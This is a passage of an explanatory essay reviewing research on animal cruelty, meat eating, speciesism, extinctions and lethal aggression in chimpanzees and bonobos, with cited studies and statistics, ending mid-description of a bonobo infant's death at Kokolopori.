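| Type of offence | Prosecuted for cruelty | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Violence** | 37% | 7% |
| **Property** | 44% | 11% |
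| **Drugs** | 37% | 11% |
| **Public disorder** | 37% | 12% |

The people who had abused animals were about five times as likely to have a record of violence. But they were also three to four times as likely to have a record of each other kind of offence, including drug crimes. If hurting animals had prepared them to hurt people, the cruelty should usually have come first. In fact it was no more likely to come before a violent offence than after one, and only 16% of the abusers went on to commit violent crimes later. (Since the records showed only when each person got caught, some of them may have started hurting animals much earlier.)

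Other research supports this. Glenn Walters (2013) pooled earlier studies and found that cruelty to animals was linked about as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime. Herzog and Arluke cite a ten-year study in which such cruelty was only weakly related to later offending. Even the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which campaigns against cruelty, accepts in its factsheet *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) that abusers don't always "graduate" from animals to people. It describes cruelty as one of several antisocial behaviours the same person may engage in.

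Childhood cruelty to animals would predict adult violence poorly even if the two were fairly strongly linked. Suppose that 10% of boys torment animals, that 5% of all boys become seriously violent men, and that the tormentors are three times as likely as the others to do so. Then only 12.5% of the tormentors become violent, compared with about 4% of the rest, and three quarters of the violent men never tormented an animal. A child who hurts animals may still need help, and someone may be hurting the child.

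### Vegetarians and people who favour hierarchy

Nobody has tested the intelligence of people who hurt animals, so the nearest evidence is about diet and attitudes. Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) studied British people born in 1970, whose childhood intelligence scores also predicted how much racism they expressed as adults. At age 30, 366 of the 8,170 people (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian, although a third of these ate fish or chicken. For each extra 15 points of childhood IQ, the odds of being vegetarian were 1.38 times as high, or 1.20 times after the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and education.

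If 4.5% of people with average IQs are vegetarian, then by the larger figure about 6% of people who score 15 points higher are vegetarian, and the other 94% eat meat. People also give up meat for their health or religion, so the result is only weak evidence that intelligence makes people care more about animals. The nine vegans in the study had scored about 10 points lower than the other vegetarians, but that group is too small to conclude much from.

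Attitudes to hierarchy may matter more. In *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*, Dhont, Hodson and Leite (2016) measured speciesism in Belgium, Britain and the United States. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and the researchers asked, for example, whether people saw anything wrong with killing animals for fur. People who were more prejudiced against ethnic minorities also tended to be more speciesist. The link shrank once the researchers accounted for social dominance orientation, or wanting some groups to rank above others, which seems to contribute to both attitudes.

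Intelligent people tend to want slightly less hierarchy, but this does not mean they must be less speciesist. If intelligence correlated at −0.1 with social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy), and social dominance orientation correlated at 0.3 with speciesism, this route would give a correlation of only −0.03 between intelligence and speciesism. Not everyone who approves of fur is cruel, since many of them would never hurt an animal themselves.

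### How Britain banned animal fights

Public attitudes to cruelty can change far more than these correlations suggest. When Elizabeth I visited Kenilworth Castle in 1575, her host entertained her by setting dogs on 13 bears. Londoners of all classes paid to see the same thing in arenas beside the Thames. Men also set dogs on bulls, and cockfighting was popular with aristocrats and labourers.

Puritans opposed these sports early on, partly because the events drew crowds who drank, gambled and ignored the Sabbath. Oliver Cromwell's government banned cockfights in 1654, but they resumed when the monarchy was restored six years later. During the eighteenth century, more people began to object on behalf of the animals.

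In 1800, the House of Commons debated a bill to ban bull-baiting. William Windham, a learned politician who had been a friend of Samuel Johnson, opposed it. He argued that it was unfair for gentlemen who hunted for pleasure to take away the amusements of the poor. George Canning, a future prime minister, claimed that the sport inspired courage. The bill lost by 43 votes to 41.

In 1822, Richard Martin, an Irish landowner, persuaded Parliament to pass a law against the cruel treatment of horses, cattle and sheep. Two years later he helped found the society that became the RSPCA, which paid inspectors to bring offenders to court. In 1835, Parliament made it illegal to keep a place for bull-baiting, bear-baiting, dogfighting or cockfighting.

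The ban came only 35 years after Windham's victory, so many people lived through both, and the inborn intelligence of the British can't have changed much. Historians give more credit to evangelical religion, the growth of cities and employers who wanted sober workers. Argument probably helped too, since campaigners spent decades writing pamphlets and sermons, but Windham and Canning argued just as ably for the other side.

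The 1835 law didn't deal with Windham's complaint about unfairness. It stopped working men from setting dogs on a bull, but it let gentlemen keep setting hounds on foxes. Parliament didn't ban that in England and Wales until 2004.

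## Why do people who dislike cruelty harm so many animals?

Only 1.8% of the American adults in Vaughn's survey admitted to deliberate cruelty to an animal, but most of the rest presumably ate meat. People who would never kick a dog pay others to confine and kill pigs, usually without wishing the pigs any harm.

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about 11 for every human being, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, takes its figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered the cows, pigs and sheep combined. The total grew by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. The true number is higher, because some countries report incompletely and the figures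 leave out the male chicks that egg producers kill (Our World in Data, *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*).

Governments report fish catches by weight, so nobody knows how many fish die. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, divided the weight of the recorded catch by the average weight of a fish. For 2019, a catch of 79.4 million tonnes and an average weight of 41 to 81 grams gave between 980 billion and 1.9 trillion fish. The average for 2000 to 2019 was higher, at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year, because fleets caught more anchoveta, a small South American anchovy, in earlier years. These estimates leave out illegal catches and fish that crews throw back dead.

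People also slaughtered an estimated 130 billion farmed fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion, according to Fishcount's *numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* that the annual number grew about nine-fold between 1990 and 2019.

How much this matters depends partly on whether fish can suffer. Mood and Brooke, who both work for animal welfare groups, cite evidence that injuries put fish in an unpleasant state, but the neuroscientist Brian Key (2016) argues that fish brains lack the structures that pain requires. If he is right, most of the animals in these totals feel no pain, but the totals still include 88 billion birds and mammals.

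### Cheap food

Most farm animals live on factory farms, which confine large numbers of animals. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports estimates by the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, that such farms hold 99% of livestock in the United States and about 74% of farmed land animals worldwide. The American figure draws on a national farm census. The global one is much rougher, partly because it relies on assumptions that another organisation made without clearly explaining them.

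Our World in Data (2024) describes some common farming practices. Dairy farmers take newborn calves from their mothers, which distresses both. Pig farmers castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic. Many chickens grow so fast that by six weeks old they struggle to stand for long.

Many farming practices harm animals for commercial reasons. Dairy farmers separate calves from their mothers so that they can sell the milk the calves would drink. Pig farmers castrate males because meat from uncastrated pigs can smell unpleasant, and they cut off part of pigs' tails because crowded pigs bite them. Many egg producers keep hens in cages that give each bird less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper, so that more hens fit in a shed. They kill male chicks soon after hatching because males of egg-laying breeds grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Most farmed fish suffocate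 in air or icy water because stunning them first would cost more.

Scientific knowledge made some of this suffering possible. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of three strains, dating from 1957, 1978 and 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain weighed an average of 0.9 kg, the 1978 strain 1.8 kg and the 2005 strain 4.2 kg. Breeders had used their skill at genetics and statistics to select for growth, and they didn't need to dislike chickens to do it. Their work made chicken cheap and left a great many birds lame.

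The suffering on farms is mostly side-effect harm. A pig farmer would have no reason to refuse a free painkiller for his pigs, whereas a sadist would refuse one for his victim. The killing is deliberate, because producing meat requires it, and farming is also domination, because farmers control almost everything about an animal's life for purposes that aren't the animal's own. But the aim is to produce food cheaply, and a farmer who gives his hens more room than his competitors do has to charge more for eggs or earn less.

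Many of the people who buy the food object to these methods when asked. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters supported a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals, although shops there had sold these products for decades. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey, 75% of American adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. If 99% of the country's livestock live on factory farms, most of these people must be mistaken, unless they think factory farming is humane. That seems unlikely, since 49% of respondents wanted to ban it.

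Bandura observed that people do more harm when they can't see or hear the victim. This applies well to someone buying bacon in a supermarket 200 miles from the slaughterhouse. Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle (2016) showed people a picture of a roasted pig either with or without its head. People who saw the head felt more empathy and disgust, and were less willing to eat the meat.

### Thinking less of the animals we eat

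People care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the "meat paradox". One way people reconcile the two is by deciding that the animals have limited minds. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow. Those who had eaten beef thought the cow deserved less moral concern. Eating beef also made them think the cow was less able to suffer, but only indirectly, by reducing their moral concern for it.

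Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three more studies with Australian students. In the first, meat-eaters rated 32 animals on mental capacities such as fear, memory and planning. The more highly they rated an animal's mental capacities, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42 across the animals) and the more wrong they thought it would be to eat it (0.80). But this could simply mean that people avoid eating animals they consider clever.

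The second study tested whether the influence also runs the other way. Students saw a cow and a lamb standing in grass and read that one would move to another paddock, while the other would go to an abattoir and then to the supermarket. They rated each animal's mind from 1 to 7. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this with a much larger group of American meat-eaters and again found that people saw less mind in the animal that would become food:

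| | Going to another paddock | Going to the abattoir |
|---|---|---|
| **66 students (2012)** | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| **959 adults (2024)** | 4.81 | 4.66 |

The replication succeeded, but the effect was small. If the differences between each person's two ratings follow a bell curve, only about 62% of the Americans rated the mental capacities of the animal bound for slaughter lower than the other animal's, where 50% would mean no effect. Even those who were about to imagine the animal as meat rated the two nearly the same.

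Jacobs and colleagues also repeated the first study and got almost the same correlations. In earlier studies with different methods, Matthew Ruby and Steven Heine found that people were more disgusted at eating animals they thought intelligent, but Catarina Possidónio and colleagues, whose list contained mostly mammals and birds, found no link between how much mind people saw in an animal and whether they would eat it. The pattern therefore depends partly on which animals a study includes. It also appears mainly when comparing animals rather than people. Americans who generally saw more mind in animals were barely less willing to eat them (−0.06).

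The third study of 2012 is the best evidence that people have a motive for seeing less mind in animals, but also the least tested, because Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat it. Students sat in front of food they were about to taste, either roast meat or apples, and wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the shop. Those expecting meat rated the animal's mind 4.03, compared with an average of 4.31 for a different animal before the essay. The ratings of those expecting apples hardly changed. Both groups had thought about slaughter, so that can't explain the difference. Across both groups, students whose ratings fell further reported slightly less negative feeling.

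Bastian and colleagues accept that many people feel no conflict when they eat a steak. Years of eating meat may have changed how these people see the animals, so that they now eat meat out of habit, without having to deny each time that the animals have minds.

People also seem to use facts about intelligence selectively. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told some participants that an animal was highly intelligent and others that it wasn't. Participants thought the intelligent version deserved more moral concern when the animal was a tapir or an imaginary species, but the information made no difference when it was a pig. Leach and colleagues (2022) found that people more committed to eating meat were also keener to avoid learning about the minds of food animals.

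### Do people rank animals by intelligence?

If people gave animals little moral weight only because they thought them unintelligent, evidence that pigs are clever should lead people to give pigs more weight. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues have tested how far beliefs about intelligence explain why people give animals so little.

Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber (2019) designed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, which asked people whether they agreed, for example, that humans have the right to use animals however they want. People's scores were fairly stable over time. Those who scored higher were more prejudiced against other groups of humans, as Dhont and colleagues had found, and were more likely to choose a meat snack over a vegetarian one. People valued some species less than others, and their beliefs about how intelligent and how capable of suffering each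 species was did not fully explain the difference.

*Humans First* (Caviola and three colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 people. Participants considered cases where an animal had mental capacities equal to or greater than a human's, and said which of the two should have priority. Most still chose the human. People did give more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they thought these capacities mattered more for animals than for humans.

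Young children favour humans over animals less strongly than adults do. Matti Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save from a sinking boat. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs, but many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one person. Adults reason better than five-year-olds, but they have also spent decades in a society that eats pigs, and Wilks and colleagues think the adult view is probably learned.

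Careful thinking doesn't reliably help animals. Caviola and Capraro (2020) asked some people to rely on emotion and others to deliberate before choosing between humans and animals. Those who deliberated favoured humans more strongly, but they showed less bias towards dogs over other animals, a bias that is hard to defend.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that favouring humans needn't be a prejudice, since loyalty to one's own kind is as reasonable as loyalty to a friend. That may justify saving a person rather than an animal when only one can be saved. It is a much weaker defence of factory farming, where animals usually suffer to keep prices lower.

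### Mammoths, sloths and sea cows

People were destroying other species long before they had farms. About 50,000 years ago, 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighed at least a tonne, according to a review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues (2024). Eleven survive, including elephants, rhinos and hippos. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and Australia's rhino-sized marsupials.

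Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) mapped the loss of 177 species of large mammals and found that it followed the spread of humans much more closely than changes in climate. Losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where the animals had never met human hunters before, and lightest in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans.

Other researchers put more of the blame on climate. Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt (2021) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how the numbers of people and large animals changed in North America. The animals declined as temperatures fell, and the researchers found no sign that growing human populations had caused the decline. But radiocarbon dates are a patchy record of population, and a few hunters could have done great damage without leaving many traces.

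Climate alone also can't easily explain the extinctions, because most of these species had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Ground sloths vanished from the American mainland around the end of the last ice age but survived for several thousand years longer on Caribbean islands, where people arrived later. Humans probably caused much of the loss worldwide, with climate making some populations easier to wipe out.

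Hunters could have driven a species to extinction without noticing. Large mammals breed slowly, so even light hunting could make deaths exceed births. Suppose the difference was 0.5% of the population each year. A population of a million would fall to 100 in about 1,800 years, but over 30 years a hunter would see numbers fall by only 14%, which he could easily blame on bad luck or the weather. Causing the extinction would have taken skill at hunting but no wish to wipe out the species.

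Better technology could make hunting a species to extinction much faster. In 1741, Georg Steller, a naturalist on a Russian expedition, described a huge, slow relative of the manatee in the North Pacific. Fur traders killed these sea cows for meat on their way to hunt otters, and the species was extinct by about 1768.

### What is left

Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated how much all living mammals weigh:

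| | Millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| **Wild land mammals** | 20 |
| **Wild marine mammals** | 40 |
| **Humans** | 390 |
| **Livestock** | 630 |

Wild mammals could weigh anywhere from 13 to 38 million tonnes in total on land and from 20 to 80 million at sea. Even at the top of both ranges, livestock would weigh several times as much as all wild mammals together. Pet and stray dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

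The same team estimated in 2025 that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s. Whaling caused much of this loss. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century. Earlier crews in rowing boats couldn't catch blue whales, which were too fast and usually sank when they died. Steam engines, explosive harpoons and compressed air to keep the bodies afloat solved these problems, and factories turned the oil into soap and margarine. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and many populations have since grown, though Antarctic blue whales remain rare.

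Great apes have also declined steeply. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues (2017) estimated that the number of western chimpanzees fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014. On Borneo, Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that more than 100,000 orangutans disappeared between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where companies cleared the forest for plantations, but most of the lost orangutans had lived in areas that still had trees. This suggests that hunting and killings by people protecting their crops were major causes.

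Disease can be just as deadly. Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues (2006) estimated that Ebola killed about 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of the Congo in 2002 and 2003. Nobody intended these deaths, and people may have had little to do with them, but a population that has already lost many animals to hunters takes longer to recover. Great apes also breed slowly. Female orangutans, for example, give birth only about once every seven or eight years.

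Apes' intelligence hasn't protected them from harm by people, but conservation work has helped. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, where guards remove snares and vets treat injured animals, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016.

### Finding a reason

As a young man, Benjamin Franklin gave up meat and fish because he thought it wrong to kill animals that had done him no harm. On a voyage from Boston, the crew fried some cod, which smelled wonderful. Franklin remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of cod, decided that if fish ate one another he could eat them, and ate the cod. "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature", he wrote in his *Autobiography*, because it lets people find a reason for whatever they want to do.

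Most people give ordinary reasons for eating meat, which take no unusual intelligence to come up with. When Piazza and colleagues (2015) asked meat-eaters to justify it, more than four fifths of the answers were that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice. These excuses matter less than the breeding programmes and fishing fleets, without which people could not kill so many animals.

People have also used reasoning to argue against these practices. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason. Peter Singer built on this in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which persuaded many people to stop eating meat.

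Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether such arguments change behaviour. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, and then collected receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. This is evidence that argument can reduce harm, although nearly half of the larger purchases by students who had discussed meat still contained it.

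Years of studying ethics don't seem to change what people eat very much. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

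Arguments have achieved more through laws, which can protect animals even when people don't change what they eat. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* described British factory farms in 1964 and caused such an outcry that the government appointed a committee. In 1965, the committee concluded that an animal should at least have room to turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs. The European Union banned barren battery cages in 2012, 48 years after Harrison's book, but still allows farmers to keep hens in larger cages with a perch and a nest.

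## How violent are great apes, and does it follow their intelligence?

People who think that intelligence leads to violence often point to chimpanzees, which are among the most intelligent animals and sometimes kill neighbouring chimpanzees in group attacks. Comparing great apes with each other tests this idea without relying on evidence from humans.

Besides humans, there are four kinds of great ape. Chimpanzees live in the forests and savannahs of equatorial Africa, and bonobos live only south of the Congo River. These two are each other's closest relatives, and both are equally closely related to humans. Gorillas, the largest apes, also live in Africa, usually in groups led by a silverback, an adult male with grey hair on his back. Orangutans live on Borneo and Sumatra, and adults spend much of their time alone.

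Apes that fight often do not necessarily kill often. Members of one group might chase and slap each other every day for decades without a death, while a calmer group might occasionally ambush and kill a stranger.

### Are some apes cleverer than others?

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave the same set of puzzles to 106 chimpanzees and 34 bonobos. Some puzzles involved objects, such as keeping track of food under a moving cup or reaching it with a stick, and others were social, such as noticing where a person was looking. Chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes, while bonobos did better at working out what others were attending to or trying to do. Neither species was clearly more intelligent overall.

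In an earlier study (2007), Herrmann's team found that chimpanzees solved about 68% of the physical problems and orangutans about 59%. Both solved only about a third of the social ones. Two-and-a-half-year-old children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical problems but solved about 74% of the social ones. The apes therefore differed much less from each other than from the children.

Even these modest differences are hard to interpret. Apes raised in sanctuaries, zoos and laboratories have had very different experience of people and test puzzles. Manuel Bohn and colleagues (2023) tested all four kinds of ape repeatedly and found that individuals differed from one another in fairly stable ways. A species can therefore look cleverer just because a small sample included a few gifted animals. Brain size doesn't settle which species is cleverest either, because gorillas have the largest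 brains of the four but also by far the largest bodies, and biologists disagree about how to adjust for body size.

Even if we could rank the four apes by intelligence, there is a one in 24 chance that the ranking would match how often they kill purely by luck, because four species can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. With six species, the chance would be one in 720. The four apes also inherited many of their traits from shared ancestors, so they aren't fully independent cases. We can learn more by comparing violence between groups of the same species, because intelligence probably varies little between them.

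### The killings at Gombe

Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960, and for years she thought they were generally gentler than people. In the early 1970s, the community she studied split, and some settled in the south of their old range. In January 1974, a party of males from the northern group caught a southern male called Godi feeding alone. They held him down, beat him and bit him, and nobody saw him again. Over the next four years, northern males attacked the other southern males until all of them were dead or missing. The northern group then moved into the empty land.

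The attackers had grown up with their victims. Goodall's team had been giving the chimpanzees bananas to bring them close enough to watch, and the animals had fought over the fruit, so some researchers suspected that people had caused the violence.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson has developed this suspicion into a general argument, most fully in *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023). He denies that male chimpanzees have an evolved tendency to kill outsiders. In his view, the worst violence happened where people had disrupted the animals' lives, for example by feeding them or destroying their habitat.

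Ferguson's best evidence is how unevenly the killings are spread. In a 2018 article, he counted 27 killings of adult and adolescent chimpanzees by other communities in a combined 426 years of observation across research sites. Fifteen came from two episodes totalling nine years, one at Gombe and one at Ngogo, in Uganda. The rate was about 1.67 killings a year during those episodes and 0.03 a year the rest of the time. If killing strangers came naturally to chimpanzees, we might expect it to be more regular.

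This argument has two weaknesses. Human wars also come in bursts, and few people take the peaceful years between them as evidence that outsiders caused the fighting. The count leaves out infants, whom chimpanzees kill more often than any other age group.

### Eighteen communities compared

In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) tested Ferguson's explanation with records from nearly all the major study sites (*Pan* is the scientific name for chimpanzees and bonobos together):

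| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities** | 18 | 4 |
| **Years of observation** | 426 | 92 |
| **Killings that observers saw** | 58 | 0 |
| **Killings inferred from strong evidence, such as bite wounds** | 41 | 0 |
| **Suspected killings** | 53 | 1 |

Excluding the suspected cases, there was about one killing every four years per chimpanzee community. If bonobos killed at the same rate, observers should have recorded about 21 killings by them, but they recorded none.

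If human disturbance causes chimpanzees to kill, killings should be more common where people have fed them, hunted them or cut down their forest, and should have increased over the decades. If chimpanzees kill because killing has benefited the killers in the past, most attackers should be males, most victims should be outsiders, and attacks should happen when the attackers are safe.

The records fit the second explanation better. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 firmer cases, the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. At one site, Kanyawara, they did so on only 1.9% of the days when researchers followed them. If that rate held everywhere, a killing by outsiders would be nearly 90 times as likely on a day with such a meeting as a killing within the community would be on any given day. When chimpanzees killed outsiders, they typically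 outnumbered the other side by eight to one.

Killings did not become more frequent over time once Wilson and colleagues allowed for the growing number of communities under observation. They then compared 16 statistical models of why some communities kill more than others. The best one used only the number of adult males, *M*, and the number of chimpanzees per square kilometre, *D*:

killings per year = exp(−3.6 + 0.081 × *M* + 0.21 × *D*)

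Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power in the brackets. At a density of 2 chimpanzees per square kilometre, a community with 10 males would kill about once every 11 years, and one with 20 males about once every 5 years. The data supported this model 6.8 times as strongly as one based on feeding, disturbance and the size of the protected area, none of which had a clear effect.

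However, 18 communities is a small sample. When Wilson and colleagues left out Ngogo, which had unusually many males and killings, the effect of the number of males was no longer clear. When they added the suspected killings or the bonobos, the effect of population density became unclear instead.

The formula also greatly underestimates killings by one community studied later. Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues (2021), in *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, report that chimpanzees at Loango, in Gabon, killed members of other communities at a rate of 0.8 a year. The formula gives about 0.06 a year for a community like this one, with only seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre. Researchers may have observed these chimpanzees during an unusually violent period, but something besides the number of males and population density probably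 matters too.

### Could people still be to blame?

Critics of Wilson's study think it measured human influence too crudely. Each site got a disturbance score between 5 and 20, based on ratings of things like hunting and damage to the forest, but two sites with the same score might have little in common. According to an article in ProSocial World, habitat loss, crop-raiding and poaching have a long history that differs from site to site, and chimpanzees adapt their behaviour to it.

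People could also increase killing indirectly, by clearing forest and crowding the surviving chimpanzees together. Density would then look like a natural cause of killing even though people had caused the crowding. Wilson and colleagues found no relation between density and their ratings of human disturbance. They think density mainly reflects how much food a forest produces.

One of their examples is weaker evidence against Ferguson than it seems. Researchers have recorded no killings among the chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, the site that people have altered most. But human settlements surround this community, and Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) report in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* that nobody has ever seen it meet another one, so its members may have had no chance to kill their neighbours.

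Ngogo is a much better example, because it had the highest rate of killing even though people had disturbed it relatively little and had never fed the animals. Researchers had thought that chimpanzees in dry savannah, who live far apart, might be less hostile to their neighbours, but chimpanzees have killed there too. In June 2020, Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues watched five males in the Issa Valley, in Tanzania, kill an infant from another community while its mother tried to pull it back (*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees*, 2023). The males bit the infant repeatedly but didn't seem to be eating it.

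As far as anyone can tell, chimpanzees kill each other even without human disturbance. Disturbance may still make killing more common in some places, and the evidence from Gombe will always be doubtful because researchers fed the chimpanzees bananas there.

### A community that split in two

The next community seen to split permanently was Ngogo, the largest known community of wild chimpanzees, with about 200 members. They belonged to two loose clusters, Western and Central, which shared a territory for 20 years. Individuals sometimes changed clusters during that time.

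Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* traces the first sign of trouble to 24 June 2015, when the primatologist Aaron Sandel was watching a Western party of chimpanzees approach a Central one. Normally they would have mingled, but the Western chimpanzees went quiet when they heard the others and then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Over the next few years the two clusters stopped mixing, and by 2018 they were separate groups with their own territories.

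*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the following seven years, members of the Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 Central males disappeared without having looked ill, so the number killed may be much higher. The attacks have continued since the period the paper covers.

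The Western group was smaller, with 83 members to the Central group's 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. Chimpanzees spread out in small parties to feed, so a smaller group can still outnumber its enemies in a fight if it stays together and catches a few of them alone.

Sandel suspects several causes of the split at Ngogo, including the community's enormous size, competition over food and mates, and a change of alpha male. Several adult males with friends in both clusters had also died in 2014. Similar changes preceded the split at Gombe. Researchers had fed the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, but nobody fed those at Ngogo, so feeding can't be the common cause.

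People may also have contributed by spreading disease, which Ferguson's argument covers as well as feeding. Jacob Negrey and colleagues (2019) reported that a respiratory virus, probably caught from humans, killed 25 members of the Ngogo community around the beginning of 2017. But the clusters had already been avoiding each other for well over a year, so the outbreak could at most have made the split worse.

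Sandel thinks the killings at Ngogo might show that broken friendships matter more in human war than the differences in religion, language or ethnicity that many researchers blame for it. The chimpanzees had no such differences, and they killed animals they had groomed and patrolled with. The split shows that an animal can come to treat old companions as enemies without any ideology, but ideology may still matter in humans, who go to war against millions of people they have never met. Sandel has cautioned against calling the conflict a civil war, although he used the phrase when he spoke to Scientific American.

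### Do bonobos deserve their reputation?

The primatologist Frans de Waal accepted Wilson's study as solid evidence that chimpanzees are violent by nature. But he pointed out that we are just as closely related to bonobos, which mingle peacefully across their borders (Weiler, 2014, *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*). Bonobos from different communities groom each other and share food. At Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, two females adopted infants from another group.

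Bonobos fight more than this picture suggests. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared males in three bonobo groups at Kokolopori, also in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with males in two chimpanzee groups at Gombe. Observers had followed one animal at a time and recorded every charge, chase, hit and bite. They spent 2,047 hours on the male bonobos alone, according to National Geographic's *Peace-loving bonobos are more aggressive than we thought*. Science Friday reports that the bonobos had 2.8 times as many aggressive interactions as the chimpanzees and 3 times as many that involved physical contact.

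In both chimpanzees and bonobos, the more aggressive males mated more. Mouginot thinks male bonobos can fight more freely because fighting is less dangerous for them. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may have to face his opponent's allies too, whereas male bonobos mostly fight alone.

Brian Hare, an anthropologist who has argued that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, told The New York Times (2024) that this idea needs refining. He still thinks bonobos differ from chimpanzees in an important way: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't."

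Bonobos can fight more often than chimpanzees and still kill less often. Suppose that males in a bonobo group have 300 fights a year and one fight in 100,000 is fatal, while males in a chimpanzee group have 100 fights a year and one in 1,000 is fatal. The bonobos fight three times as often, but the chimpanzees kill about 33 times as often. Even among chimpanzees, deaths are rare compared with fights. *A 25-Year Retrospective Review of Mortality in Chimpanzees* reports that 13 chimpanzees in accredited American zoos died from attacks by other chimpanzees over 25 years.

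Bonobos may not generally fight more, either. Another comparison of wild males found more physical aggression in chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, than in bonobos at Wamba. It covered only one group of each species, so the results may depend on which groups researchers study.

Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, tried to solve this problem by studying many more groups. They recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in European zoos among 101 chimpanzees in 9 groups and 88 bonobos in 13 groups. Overall, they found no difference between the species, whether they counted all aggression or only acts involving physical contact.

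Male chimpanzees committed nearly six times as many aggressive acts as female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos committed about the same number. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and male aggression against females made up a larger share of all aggression in chimpanzees than in bonobos. In each species, the sex that usually dominates committed more of the aggression between males and females.

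Bryon and colleagues found no overall difference in aggression between bonobos and chimpanzees, but their results are too uncertain to show that the species are equal. Their best estimate was that bonobos were about 8% more aggressive, with a margin of error from about half as aggressive as chimpanzees to more than twice as aggressive. The uncertainty is so large because groups of the same species varied widely. The most aggressive bonobo group had roughly eight times the rate of aggression of the least aggressive one. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive.

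Zoo groups also have no neighbours to fight, so a study of this kind provides no evidence about raids on other communities, in which wild chimpanzees do most of their killing.

### An infant's death at Kokolopori

*A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack at Kokolopori in August 2024. Two bonobo communities were feeding near each other when four females and a male from one chased Rose, a female from the other, and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, a six-year-old female from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, who was clinging to her and looked unhurt. The young female's adolescent brother then took the infant, held her upside down while she screamed, dropped her from about three metres and dragged her along the ground.

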